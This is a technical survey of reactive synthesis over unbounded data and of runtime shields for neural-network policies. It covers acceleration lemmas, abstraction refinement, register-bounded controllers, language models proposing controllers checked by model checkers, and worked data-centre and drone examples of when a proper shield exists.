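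A person can see that the queue will become empty, because an integer that falls at every step must eventually reach 0. Programmers prove that a loop ends in the same way, by finding a ranking function, which is a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. Attractor acceleration uses this argument in the backward computation. A player's attractor is the set of all situations from which that player can force the run into a target, so for LTLf the winning region is the controller's attractor of the accepting nodes.

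The argument takes the form of an acceleration lemma. For the queue it has three parts:

- base: y ≤ 0
- step: y < ȳ
- conclusion: y is any integer

The lemma means that if the run starts in the conclusion and a player can force the step every time, the run eventually reaches the base. Before using the lemma, the tool checks two conditions with a solver. First, the base must lie inside the set already found, which is true here because that set starts as y ≤ 0. Second, from every situation in the conclusion but outside the base, the controller must be able to force the step whatever the environment does. Here it can do so by removing a job. The tool then adds every integer to the set at once, the next round adds nothing, and the computation ends. Over the rationals, each step must lower y by at least a fixed amount, because otherwise y could halve forever without reaching 0.

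The same reasoning solves Winkler's Example 9, in which the controller waits for a rising x to reach a fixed y. The decreasing quantity here is y − x, and a lemma can add every case with y > x at once.

A yes answer from this method is correct because acceleration adds only situations from which the player can win. A no answer is also correct because, as in Winkler's procedure, the computation stops only when an ordinary round adds nothing at any node. A timeout leaves realizability open, but if the controller has to reach a target and the start is still not winning after m rounds, no strategy guarantees reaching it within m steps.

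### Building complicated lemmas from simple ones

Finding a lemma is the hard part. In the first version of the technique, from 2024, the tool leaves the lemma's parts as unknown functions that a solver must find together. In complex games, the resulting constraints become too large. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) instead builds lemmas from simple inequalities.

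Their first example shows why one inequality may not be enough. The controller must bring y down to 0 or below. At each step the environment picks an integer i and a truth value b. If b is true or x ≤ 0, the controller can lower y by 1, but x then becomes i. Otherwise y stays the same and the controller can lower x.

The controller can ensure that each step either lowers y or lowers x while leaving y unchanged, though neither variable falls at every step. Since x cannot keep falling and stay positive, y must eventually fall too. This argument is lexicographic because x matters only when y is unchanged, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Each time y falls, the environment can make x arbitrarily large, so plain iteration would need a new infinite series of rounds for every value of y. Heim and Dimitrova report that earlier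 tools fail on this example.

Each lemma has a fourth part, called "stay", that makes such combinations possible. It describes steps that lose no progress. For y, it is y ≤ ȳ. The player no longer has to make progress at every step, only infinitely often, as long as the steps in between satisfy "stay". The player can therefore make progress on one lemma while only satisfying "stay" for the other. The tool derives simple lemmas from the inequalities in the target, combines them, and checks whether the player can force the combined step. If the player can do so only under an extra condition, the tool can look for another lemma that makes this condition true first.

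Heim and Dimitrova also reuse lemmas. In one of their games, the controller must return to a location infinitely often while keeping a variable c at −200 or above. The computation would have to repeat the same argument about 200 times, for the targets c ≥ −200, c ≥ −199, and so on. They instead prove the result once, as an "enforcement summary" with a parameter in place of the number. Summaries helped on most benchmarks with this kind of repetition, but computing them sometimes added significant overhead.

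They implemented the method in the open-source tool from *Issy* (2025), which accepts both temporal formulas and games as input. They then compared it with other tools on 239 benchmarks from the literature, with one processor core, 6 GB of memory and 20 minutes for each run:

| Tool | Benchmarks attempted | Solved | Timed out | Error or out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular acceleration | 239 | 195 | 40 | 4 |
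| Issy | 239 | 191 | 32 | 16 |
| Issy without acceleration | 239 | 113 | 71 | 55 |
| MuVal | 239 | 84 | 80 | 75 |
| Syntheos | 180 | 47 | 37 | 96 |
| sweap | 206 | 20 | 59 | 127 |

Acceleration raises the number of benchmarks Issy solves from 113 to 191. The modular version solves only four more in total, although it solves 13 that no other tool in the comparison does. Its advantage is larger on a second set of benchmarks, but Heim and Dimitrova wrote most of those themselves and expected them to need complicated lemmas.

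The results for the last three tools partly reflect how the benchmarks were translated. *Issy* notes that infinite-state synthesis, unlike Boolean synthesis, has no common input format, so Heim and Dimitrova translated benchmarks between formats automatically. Because sweap does not support unbounded inputs or outputs, their translation spreads each such number over several steps, which can slow the tool down. They discarded hand-translated benchmarks from earlier comparisons because some contained serious mistakes, such as assumptions that can never be true. Such an assumption makes every specification realizable, so a tool can correctly answer yes without showing anything about the intended problem.

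### Translating numbers into propositions and correcting mistakes

Abstraction refinement starts with a propositional game, in which each arithmetic constraint is just a proposition. A standard tool solves this game, and a solver then checks whether the winner could follow the strategy with actual numbers. If not, the strategy is spurious, and the method adds a formula that rules out the mistake and solves the game again.

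Without lookback, a finite table of possible combinations makes the translation exact, but with lookback an exact translation may be impossible. *Symbolic ω-Automata with Obligations* (Di Stefano, 2025) gives the example of traces in which x rises by 1 at every step. No automaton with finitely many states can recognise exactly these traces, even if its transitions can test numbers.

Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2025), in *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, handle lookback by replacing each previous value ȳ with a new variable, which we can call p, and letting the environment choose it. In one of their examples, the environment must keep x below 10, and the controller must always choose an output greater than the next x:

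G(x < 10) → XG(x < ȳ).

The controller can do this by always choosing 11. But if p replaces ȳ, the environment wins by setting both x and p to 9 at every step. This strategy is spurious because p is supposed to be the controller's previous output, so the environment can't set p to 9 if that output was 11.

The tool finds the mistake by checking each pair of consecutive moves in the strategy. It then computes the values of p for which the environment's move is possible. The environment needs an x that is below 10 and at least p, and such an x exists exactly when p < 10. This leads to the formula

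G(X(p < 10) → y < 10),

which is true whenever p really is the previous value of y. Rodríguez and colleagues call such a formula a reactive tautology. It introduces a new predicate, y < 10, which the original specification does not contain. The tool adds the formula to the environment's assumptions and solves the game again. The controller now wins by choosing 11, because the environment can no longer set p below 10 at the next step.

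If this method finds a specification realizable, that result is final, because choosing p only gives the environment extra power. A finding of unrealizability is final only if the environment's strategy passes the check on consecutive moves. If the strategy fails the check, the tool adds another tautology and continues, possibly forever. A timeout therefore doesn't show whether the specification is realizable, even if the last game was unrealizable. If all values have fixed bounds, only finitely many different tautologies exist, and Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the method always ends.

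The method's implementation, Syntheos, decided 20 of 52 specifications within a limit of 20 minutes each, while the best specialised tool decided 39. The specialised tools use a narrower language, in which the controller chooses from a fixed list of assignments, such as adding 1 to y. That language cannot express a relation such as y > ȳ. Syntheos solved three specifications that none of the specialised tools could solve, and a fourth that they cannot express. In the fourth, x starts at 0 and rises at every step but must also become negative, and Syntheos rejected it in one second. On 25 benchmarks without lookback, where the method always terminates, Syntheos took at most two seconds each. The earlier exhaustive translation failed to finish eight of them within 12 hours.

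Finding the tautologies takes most of the time. Rodríguez and colleagues wrote five realizable specifications in which the environment's behaviour depends on earlier values. The slowest took 84 seconds, but only 2 seconds when they supplied the tautologies by hand.

Another experiment used a water-tank controller with numbers bounded to ranges of different sizes. Giving every value its own proposition worked only at the smallest size. Syntheos needed 1,926 seconds when the size parameter was 10, but 13 seconds when it was 100,000. A wide range lets the controller stay well away from the limits, so the tool can find a simple strategy that treats most values alike.

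Checking consecutive moves can't detect every mistake in an abstraction. In the queue example, suppose the propositional game records only whether y is positive. Removing one job from a long queue leaves y positive, so the game lets the environment keep y positive after every removal. Each of these moves is possible by itself, but they can't continue forever. A refinement that adds only comparisons with constants might produce y ≤ 1, then y ≤ 2, and so on, just as the backward computation does.

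*Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (2025), by Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues, presents the tool sweap, which addresses this problem. The players in its games choose only Boolean variables, and these choices determine the moves in an infinite-state arena (*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, 2025). The tool passes a propositional abstraction to an ordinary LTL synthesis tool and handles unbounded loops by "liveness refinement". For the queue, a suitable refinement would bring the ranking argument into the propositional game as a formula requiring that if y falls infinitely often, it also rises infinitely often or reaches 0.

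### Limiting the controller's memory

Another option is to search only for controllers of a certain size. Dauvier, Filiot and Reynier, in *Register-Bounded Synthesis from Constraint LTL*, consider controllers with finitely many states and r registers. At each step, such a controller compares the inputs with the numbers in its registers, may store some of the inputs, and sets each output to the number in a register.

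For example, suppose the output y must always be at least the input x and must never decrease. The controller needs only one register. At each step, it stores x if x is larger than the stored number, then outputs the stored number, which is the largest input so far.

Dauvier and colleagues prove that if constraints compare integers only by order and equality, an algorithm can decide, for any given r, whether a controller with r registers exists. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. For the same specifications, Bhaskar and Praveen proved that realizability by unrestricted controllers is undecidable. Their reduction needs a controller that can show a jump is incorrect by outputting an integer strictly between two inputs. A register controller can do this only if that integer was an input and is still in a register.

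The algorithm turns the problem into a finite game about comparisons and register updates, which requires recognising which infinite sequences of comparisons are possible with numbers. Suppose a natural number x starts at a fixed y, falls several times, returns to y, falls again, and so on. This is possible only if the descents have a maximum length, and no finite automaton can check for such a limit. However, if a finite-state register controller fails, it also fails on some sequence of comparisons that eventually repeats. In a repeating sequence, the descents between returns always have a limit, so a finite automaton can correctly classify all the sequences needed to check the controller.

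A yes for r registers comes with a working controller, while a no rules out only controllers with r registers, so one with more might still work. A program can try r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it will eventually find a register controller if one exists. If it times out after ruling out every r up to 5, no controller with five or fewer registers exists.

Even if the answer is no for every r, the specification may be realizable. For example, an ordinary controller can satisfy G(y > x) by outputting x + 1, but at the first step a register controller has received no number except x, so it can't output anything larger. Alice's cloud problem has the same difficulty, because her bound must exceed every demand she has seen so far.

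### Having a language model propose a controller

A language model can also write a candidate controller. A model checker then examines all the controller's possible runs and either proves that the controller satisfies the specification or returns a counterexample, a run that violates it. The guarantee comes entirely from the checker, so it does not depend on how the language model produced the candidate.

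*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares two language models with ltlsynt, Spot's synthesis tool for infinite traces, on 433 realizable specifications from the 2025 SYNTCOMP competition, all with Boolean signals. GPT-5 had one attempt at each, with medium reasoning effort and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. The much smaller open model Qwen-2.5-Coder could try repeatedly for ten minutes but got no feedback on its mistakes.

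ltlsynt produced 396 controllers, and the model checker confirmed 354 of them before its own time limit. GPT-5 solved 229 and Qwen 50. When GPT-5 had to write a low-level circuit instead of the model checker's own input language, it solved only 150. Of its 204 failures in the easier format, 72 ran out of tokens, 51 contained syntax errors, 40 violated the specification and 41 exceeded the time limit during checking. ltlsynt was also much faster, taking 4.6 seconds on average for the specifications it solved, compared with 107 for GPT-5.

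*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reached a different result two months later with newer models, more reasoning and feedback. It used all 1,586 specifications from the competition's LTL track, including unrealizable ones. The language model had to write, in the hardware language Verilog, either a controller or an environment strategy that proves the specification unrealizable. If the model checker found a counterexample, the language model received it and could repair its answer up to twice.

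| Specifications solved (of 1,586) | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

ltlsynt had won the competition with 1,297 solved, so GPT-5.5 beat it even without feedback. Reasoning made the largest difference, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications with reasoning switched off. Its first attempts were correct for 640 realizable and 752 unrealizable specifications, so it did not succeed only on one kind. The paper's table also lists GPT-5 with 229 of 1,586, which is misleading because Egolf and colleagues attempted only 433.

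In both experiments, a controller that passes the check proves that the specification is realizable. In *Natural Synthesis*, an environment strategy that passes proves that the specification is unrealizable. If no proposal passes, realizability remains unknown, because the language model does not search systematically and may have missed a simple answer.

A language model could also write controllers that use unbounded integers, and any that passed a sound verifier would be correct, but the verifier might not return an answer. Model checking with Boolean signals always ends given enough time and memory, whereas checking a controller that uses unbounded integers is undecidable in general. This is because such a controller can simulate a two-counter machine, and checking whether it ever reaches the halt instruction would decide whether the machine halts.

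One experiment in *Natural Synthesis* comes close to this situation. The language models had to write a single design that works for any number of clients. Both synthesis and verification are undecidable for this problem, so the model checker could test only particular sizes, up to the largest in the competition. On average, Gemini's designs passed these tests for 38.3 of 57 specifications and GPT-5.5's for 35.7. The tests can prove that a design is wrong, but not that it works for larger sizes.

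Unrealizability is also harder to establish with unbounded data. For a Boolean specification, one of the players always has a finite-state winning strategy, so a language model could always write down a correct answer. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that this cannot hold in general with lookback. If it did, a program could decide realizability by listing both players' finite-state strategies and checking each one until it found a winner, but realizability with lookback is undecidable.

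Language models could also propose the lemmas that the other methods need. Acceleration lemmas and reactive tautologies are much shorter than whole controllers, and finding them is often the slowest step. A solver can check whether a proposed lemma applies, so a bad suggestion would waste time but could not lead to a wrong answer.

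## Why a shield for a learned policy needs a realizability check

The methods described so far build a whole controller from a specification. But many AI controllers are neural networks trained on tasks that are hard to specify. A shield leaves the network in place and replaces only the outputs that would break the specification. It can keep doing this only if the specification is realizable, so designers need to establish that before deploying the shield.

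### The shielding loop

A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that chooses an output from what the system observes. At each time step, a shielded system goes through the same loop:

1. The environment supplies an input.
2. The policy proposes an output.
3. The shield checks the proposal against the specification, using the input and whatever it has stored about earlier steps.
4. If the proposal is permitted, the system uses it. If not, the shield replaces it with an output that is.

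*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two rules over the integers. Whenever x is below 10, y must be greater than 9 at the next step. Whenever x is at least 10, y must be at most x at the same step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 15 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Policy's proposal for y | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
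| Output after the check | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 10 |

The shield intervenes only at the fifth step. The previous input was below 10, so y must be greater than 9. The current input is 10, so y can be at most 10. Only 10 satisfies both rules. When several outputs satisfy the rules, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one closest to the proposal, so that the policy keeps as much control as possible.

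If the second rule required y < x instead of y ≤ x, the shield would need an integer greater than 9 and less than 10 at the fifth step, and none exists. Kim and colleagues call a shield proper if it always has a permitted output. They report that most shielding techniques can reach states where no action meets all the safety criteria, and that a default safe action, such as stopping, is not always available.

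### Why the network makes no difference

A proper shield exists exactly when the specification is realizable. If it is realizable, some strategy always satisfies it, and a shield could replace every proposal with that strategy's output. This would make the policy pointless, but the shield would always have a permitted output. Conversely, if a proper shield exists, it can be connected to a policy that proposes 0 at every step. Together they give a permitted output after every history of inputs, so they form a winning strategy.

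Neither half of this argument depends on the network's size, architecture or training. Kim and colleagues check realizability before deployment, using only the dynamics of the environment, the safety requirements and the range of possible inputs. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a shield needs no access to the inside of the network, works for many versions of it, and usually takes less computation to build than the network takes to verify. The same is true of shields that only limit the probability of a violation. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the bound behind its guarantee depends only on the safety dynamics, the parts of the environment's behaviour that matter for safety.

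The network affects how often the shield intervenes and how well the system performs its task. A good policy may happen to avoid every situation in which a faulty shield would get stuck, but proving this would require verifying the network itself. If the specification is unrealizable, further training cannot fix the problem, because for every policy, with or without a shield, some environment behavior leads to a violation.

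Realizability also doesn't show that the rules are the right ones. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, an agent at position x on a line moves by a at each step and should never go below 0. They write this requirement, which they call highly simplified, as "if x < 1, then a must not be below −1". The rule always permits some action, so a proper shield exists. But at x = 0.5 it permits a = −1, which takes the agent to −0.5. Keeping the agent at 0 or above requires a ≥ −x.

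### A filter that gets stuck

Suppose a data centre has ten servers and keeps y of them running to meet a demand of x. Demand is a whole number from 0 to 10. It can fall by any amount but rises by at most 3 per step. The number of running servers must always cover demand, and it can change by at most 2 per step:

G(x ≤ y ≤ 10) ∧ X_w G(−2 ≤ y − ȳ ≤ 2).

A policy that has learned to save electricity proposes y = x whenever it can. A simple filter might check only whether each proposal obeys the rules at the current step. When demand is 0, it would let the policy run no servers. If demand then rises to 3, the data centre needs at least three servers but can have at most two running. No output now satisfies the rules, even though every earlier output did.

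*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes the same trap for a car near a wall. A position may be safe for a parked car, but a crash is unavoidable if the car arrives there too fast to brake in time.

A filter that looks one step ahead starts with one server, because it can then have three running when demand reaches 3. But it can have only five when demand reaches 6. With two steps of lookahead, it starts with two servers and gets stuck when demand reaches 9. With three, it starts with three servers, then runs five, seven, nine and ten as demand rises to 3, 6, 9 and 10. The rules don't specify how many steps are enough, so one has to compute it.

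The example also shows that a proper shield must be defined carefully. Kim and colleagues require a permitted action for every input and every state of the shield's memory, and they describe these states as those in which no violation has occurred. After x = 0 and y = 0, no violation has occurred, but the next step may have no permitted output. The definition works if the memory can contain only histories that the shield would have allowed.

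### Computing the winning region backward

For tasks that end, the backward computation started with the accepting states and added to them. For a shield, it starts with every situation that obeys the rules and removes those from which the environment can force a violation. A situation here is a pair of demand and output, and Pre is the controllable preimage:

Safe₀ = all pairs (x, y) with x ≤ y ≤ 10

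Safeᵢ₊₁ = Safeᵢ ∩ Pre(Safeᵢ)

Safeᵢ therefore contains the pairs from which the controller can obey the rules for at least i more steps. Extra servers never make it harder to obey these rules, so one number is enough to describe each set at each level of demand. Let mᵢ(x) be the smallest y for which (x, y) is in Safeᵢ. The worst the environment can do is to raise demand as far as possible, and the controller can add at most two servers in response, so

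m₀(x) = x

mᵢ₊₁(x) = max(x, mᵢ(min(x + 3, 10)) − 2).

For example, m₁(0) = m₀(3) − 2 = 1. The rounds give:

| Demand x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Round 3 and later | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

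The three rounds remove 8, 5 and 2 of the 66 pairs, and a fourth removes none, so the remaining 51 pairs are the winning region. The last row follows from how the margin between servers and demand changes. Each time demand rises by 3 and the controller adds two servers, the margin shrinks by 1. The controller therefore needs one spare server for each full rise of 3 that demand can still make without exceeding 10.

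At the first step there is no previous output to restrict the controller, so it can always choose a y in the winning region, and the specification is therefore realizable. This is clear even without computation, because running all ten servers all the time obeys every rule. But a shield that enforced this would save no electricity. The winning region shows how few servers the shield can allow without risking a later violation. As Cano and colleagues explain, the least intrusive shield blocks an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

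The system's starting state also matters. If all servers are off before the first step and demand is 0, the controller can start at most two, but it needs three. The environment can then force a violation that no shield can prevent.

While the system runs, the shield needs to remember only its previous output. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) notes that in games of this kind, a winning strategy can always choose its action from the current state alone. Here the state includes the previous output, because one of the rules refers to it. If the controller cannot observe the whole state, it may need to remember more of the history.

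### Rules that must hold for as long as the system runs

The server rules would be almost trivial to satisfy as an LTLf specification, because the controller could run enough servers at the first step and end the trace there. A shield cannot end the trace, because it must provide an output at every step for as long as the system runs. The rules therefore have to hold on infinite traces.

Rules like these are safety properties, which means that every violation is apparent after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. "The parcel is eventually delivered" is not a safety property, because a late parcel can still arrive.

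With a shield, the players therefore switch roles. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) describes a game between a reaching player, who wins if the play ever enters a target set, and a safety player, who wins otherwise. The controller is the reaching player in LTLf synthesis, where the target is acceptance. A shield is the safety player, because the environment wins if it reaches a violation.

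| | LTLf synthesis | Shielding |
|---|---|---|
| The controller wins if | it reaches acceptance once | it never breaks a rule |
| The backward computation | adds situations to the accepting ones | removes situations from the permitted ones |
| A search over more and more steps can confirm | that a controller exists | that no proper shield exists |

### Demand without a limit

With ten servers there are finitely many situations, so the computation has to end. Without either cap, demand and the number of servers can be any non-negative integers, but demand still rises by at most 3 per step and the number of servers still changes by at most 2.

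To survive one more step, the controller needs y + 2 ≥ x + 3, which means y ≥ x + 1. To survive two more, it needs y ≥ x + 2, and in general

mₙ(x) = x + n.

Each round removes more situations, and the iteration never ends. The start passes the test in every round because the controller can still choose any y at the first step. For every n, it can start with x + n servers and survive n more steps.

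Yet no proper shield exists. The controller's first output fixes the initial margin y − x. The environment can raise demand by 3 at every step, which shrinks the margin by at least 1 per step until the controller violates the rules. If the controller starts with 1,000 spare servers, the environment can force a violation 1,001 steps later. Winkler's Example 9, where the controller waits for x to reach a number chosen at the start, is the opposite case. The controller always wins, but no finite round of the computation establishes this.

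Unbounded numbers don't always cause this problem. If demand can rise by at most 2 per step, the controller can always keep up, so the first round removes nothing and the computation ends. If the run has a known maximum length, the computation needs only that many rounds. In a run of 1,000 steps, the controller can obey the rules throughout by starting with 999 spare servers, although that may be impractical.

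### What a bounded search can confirm

In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for short proofs that a shield cannot exist. They make a copy of every variable for each of k steps and use a solver to check whether the environment can force a violation within those steps. They treat requirements about later steps as satisfied.

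They illustrate the search with an integer specification from earlier: after x < 2, the next y must be greater than 1, and if x ≥ 2, then y must be less than x. For k = 1 the solver finds no forced violation. For k = 2 it has to decide the formula

∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₁ ∀y₂ ¬(both rules hold at steps 1 and 2),

and it finds x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. This is a complete explanation of why no shield works, and it is much easier to read than an automaton for the environment's strategy.

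In this formula the environment fixes all its inputs in advance. Sometimes it does better by reacting to the controller, which the formula can express by alternating the quantifiers: ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂. In another of their examples, the environment starts with x = 7. If the controller answers with a negative y, its next output must be greater than 9, and otherwise its next output must be at most 9. The environment then chooses 10 in the first case, which requires y < 10, or 18 in the second, which requires y > 18. Either way the controller has no permitted integer left. (The paper's printed solution switches between 10 and 18 at y = 5, but the switch has to be at 0.)

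If the search finds a forced violation, the specification is unrealizable. If it finds none up to the chosen limit, it returns "uncertain". It would return "uncertain" at every limit both for the data centre with unlimited demand, where no shield exists, and for the data centre with ten servers, where one does.

A two-counter machine shows that no improvement to the search can confirm every shield that works. The first reduction required the controller to list a machine's configurations until the machine halted. Now require that it never halt:

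(q = 1 ∧ c₁ = 2 ∧ c₂ = 0) ∧ X_w G(Rules) ∧ G(q ≠ 4).

At each step, the controller's only permitted output is the machine's next configuration. The machine in the earlier example reached its halt instruction at step 8, so a shield for this specification would allow an output at each of the first seven steps and none at the eighth. For other machines, a proper shield exists exactly when the machine runs forever. A procedure that eventually confirmed every realizable safety specification would therefore recognise every machine that never halts, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

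One can still confirm many individual shields, but this takes an argument that covers infinitely many steps. It is enough to find a set of permitted situations that the controller can enter at the first step and never has to leave. The last row of the server table describes such a set, as does y ≥ x when demand is unlimited but rises by at most 2 per step.

When the safety player wins, the solver that Faella and Parlato use can return a formula describing situations to avoid. The formula may include some safe situations, but they prove that it still gives the player a winning strategy, which is to stay outside the set it describes. In one of their tests, a controller that makes a yes-or-no choice at each step must keep a temperature within given bounds, and the solver took 0.01 seconds to prove that it can.

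### When a forced failure has a bounded length

Many policies choose from a fixed list of actions, such as the button presses in a video game. If the controller has finitely many possible outputs at each step and no proper shield exists, the environment can force a violation within some fixed number of steps. The proof is the earlier argument from König's lemma with the players swapped.

In these games exactly one player has a winning strategy, so if no proper shield exists, the environment has one. Once that strategy is fixed, only the controller's outputs can vary, so the histories without a violation form a tree with finitely many branches at every step. The tree has no infinite path, because such a path would let the controller avoid violations forever against a winning strategy. The tree is therefore finite, and its depth bounds the number of steps before a violation.

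If there are finitely many outputs and the theory is decidable, a search over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually detect that a specification has no proper shield whenever that is the case. This holds even if the environment has infinitely many possible inputs, because its strategy selects only one after each history.

The data centre with unlimited demand shows why the argument needs finitely many outputs. After the first step, the controller has at most five choices, from two servers fewer to two more. Only its first output is unrestricted, but that is enough to let it postpone a violation beyond any limit set in advance. If the first output is instead fixed at 100 and the first demand is 0, the environment can force a violation 101 steps later.

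This affects Theorem 5 in the paper on explanations, where Rodríguez and colleagues state that for every unrealizable safety specification, their search with alternating quantifiers succeeds for some k. In the proof, they observe that the environment reaches a violation after finitely many steps, but this is also true of the data centre with unlimited demand, where no single k works. The theorem still holds for the specifications they consider, which don't carry numbers from one step to the next. Boolean abstraction turns these into games in which the controller has finitely many choices, so the argument from König's lemma applies. They leave for future work specifications that pass richer data between steps.

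If the controller can choose arbitrary integers, no other procedure can fill this gap. Let the controller run a two-counter machine that stays at its halt instruction h once it gets there. At the first step, the controller also chooses a timer t, which then falls by 1 at every step. The rule is

G(t > 0 ∨ q = h).

If the machine halts, the controller can choose a timer that lasts until then, and it is safe forever afterwards. If the machine never halts, the timer eventually runs out, whatever the controller chose. A proper shield is therefore impossible exactly when the machine never halts, and no procedure can confirm all such cases. Combined with the construction in which the machine must never halt, this shows that neither the existence nor the impossibility of a shield is semi-decidable, so any correct procedure will miss some cases where a shield exists and some where none does.

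Restricting the controller to a finite set of outputs would avoid half of this difficulty, but *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* notes that this rules out many natural synthesis problems. For example, designers may not want to limit steering angles, motor forces or doses to a short list.

### The guarantee depends on the environment model

The winning region for the data centre assumes that demand rises by at most 3 per step. Other assumptions give different minimum numbers of servers:

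| Demand x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by at most 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rises by at most 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Can jump to any value up to 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Suppose the designers assumed that demand rises by at most 3 at a time, but it can rise by 4. At a demand of 0, the shield allows three servers. When demand rises to 4, the shield's table requires six, but only five can be running. Five still cover the demand, so no rule is broken yet. If demand then rises to 8, at most seven servers can be running, and the data centre fails. The proof behind the shield was correct, but only for environments that keep to the assumed limit.

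A weaker assumption about demand is safer but requires more spare capacity. With no limit on how fast demand can rise, the shield must keep at least eight servers running even when none are needed. If the number of servers could change by only 2 per step and no spare capacity were allowed, a shield might not exist under the same assumption.

Designers often have to estimate the environment's behaviour from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe that existing shielding techniques typically assume knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, which designers seldom have. If a shield treats estimated probabilities as exact, errors in the estimates can invalidate its guarantee.

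The method instead uses the data to build, for each situation and action, a set of possible probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. The shield then allows only behaviour that keeps the probability of obeying the rules above a chosen threshold, even if an adversary picks the worst probabilities from these sets. More data makes the sets smaller, so the shield can restrict the policy less. The guarantee is weaker than that of a proper shield because the sets might not contain the true probabilities, and even if they do, the system may break a rule with some small probability.

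An environment model can also give the environment too much power. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a drone that must avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. No shield exists for it, and their search found two explanations. In one, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. In the other, the wind changes direction in response to the drone's movements, which real wind may not do from one step to the next.

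The default settings of their simulator show how the first can happen. In each direction, the drone can move itself by at most 0.5 per step, while the wind can move it by up to 0.6. A wind that always blows towards an obstacle can therefore push the drone at least 0.1 closer to it each step. The simulator draws the wind at random, so a long run of such wind is unlikely, and a trained policy might rarely crash. But a proper shield has to work against every wind that the model allows. The designers could make the specification realizable by assuming weaker or steadier wind, but the shield would then protect the drone only when the wind meets that assumption.

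## Shields that take earlier actions into account: what has been built and measured

Realizability may be undecidable for rules that compare numbers across steps, so researchers who build shields for numeric outputs restrict what the shields can store. Rodríguez and colleagues' shields record which constraints held at earlier steps but not the numbers themselves, so they can enforce "if y was above 9, it must now be at most 5", but not "y may change by at most 2". Kim and colleagues let a shield store recent positions and actions, but they check the shield as if an opponent had chosen those positions and actions.

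### Two ways to build a shield from a Boolean solution

Both designs by Rodríguez and colleagues start with Boolean abstraction, but they differ in what they take from the solution of the resulting Boolean game.

The first design uses a single winning controller, which selects one combination of true and false constraints at each step, such as "y > 9 and y ≤ x". The shield accepts the policy's proposal if it makes exactly the same constraints true and false. Otherwise, a solver computes a number that does. With numeric outputs, one combination usually leaves the policy many values to choose from. If all outputs were Boolean, the design would be pointless because the policy would have to copy the controller.

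The second design uses the whole winning region. The shield works out which constraints the proposal satisfies and accepts it if the controller can still obey the rules afterwards.

The two designs behave differently in the earlier shielding example, which requires y > 9 after an input below 10 and y ≤ x when x is at least 10. Of the policy's proposals 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11, only the last broke a rule, and the second design replaces only that one. If the first design uses a controller that makes y > 9 at every step and also y ≤ x whenever x is at least 10, it replaces the 6 and the 5 as well, although no rule forbids them. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the second design would leave unchanged any sequence of outputs produced by the first. However, the winning region takes longer to compute, and the first design can use mature tools that produce only one controller.

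A simplification in the abstraction can cause further unnecessary replacements. In the example, the input x = 9 leaves the controller two combinations, and any smaller integer leaves it three. Choosing a smaller integer never helps the environment, so the abstraction can ignore those inputs without changing whether the specification is realizable. But the resulting shield treats x = 0 as if it were 9. It then rejects y = 2, which is neither above 9 nor at most x, even when the previous input was 15 and no rule forbids the output.

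When the shield has to replace a proposal y, it can look for the closest permitted value y′. The solver treats the rules as hard constraints and closeness as a soft constraint, which it satisfies only if it can:

∀z (z is permitted → |y′ − y| ≤ |z − y|).

(The paper prints < instead of ≤, but no value can satisfy the strict inequality, because z may be y′ itself.) If the permitted values are 6 to 9 and the policy proposes 4, the replacement is 6. A closest permitted value always exists over the integers but may not exist over the reals. For example, if the rule is y > 5, then for any permitted real number there is another one closer to 4.

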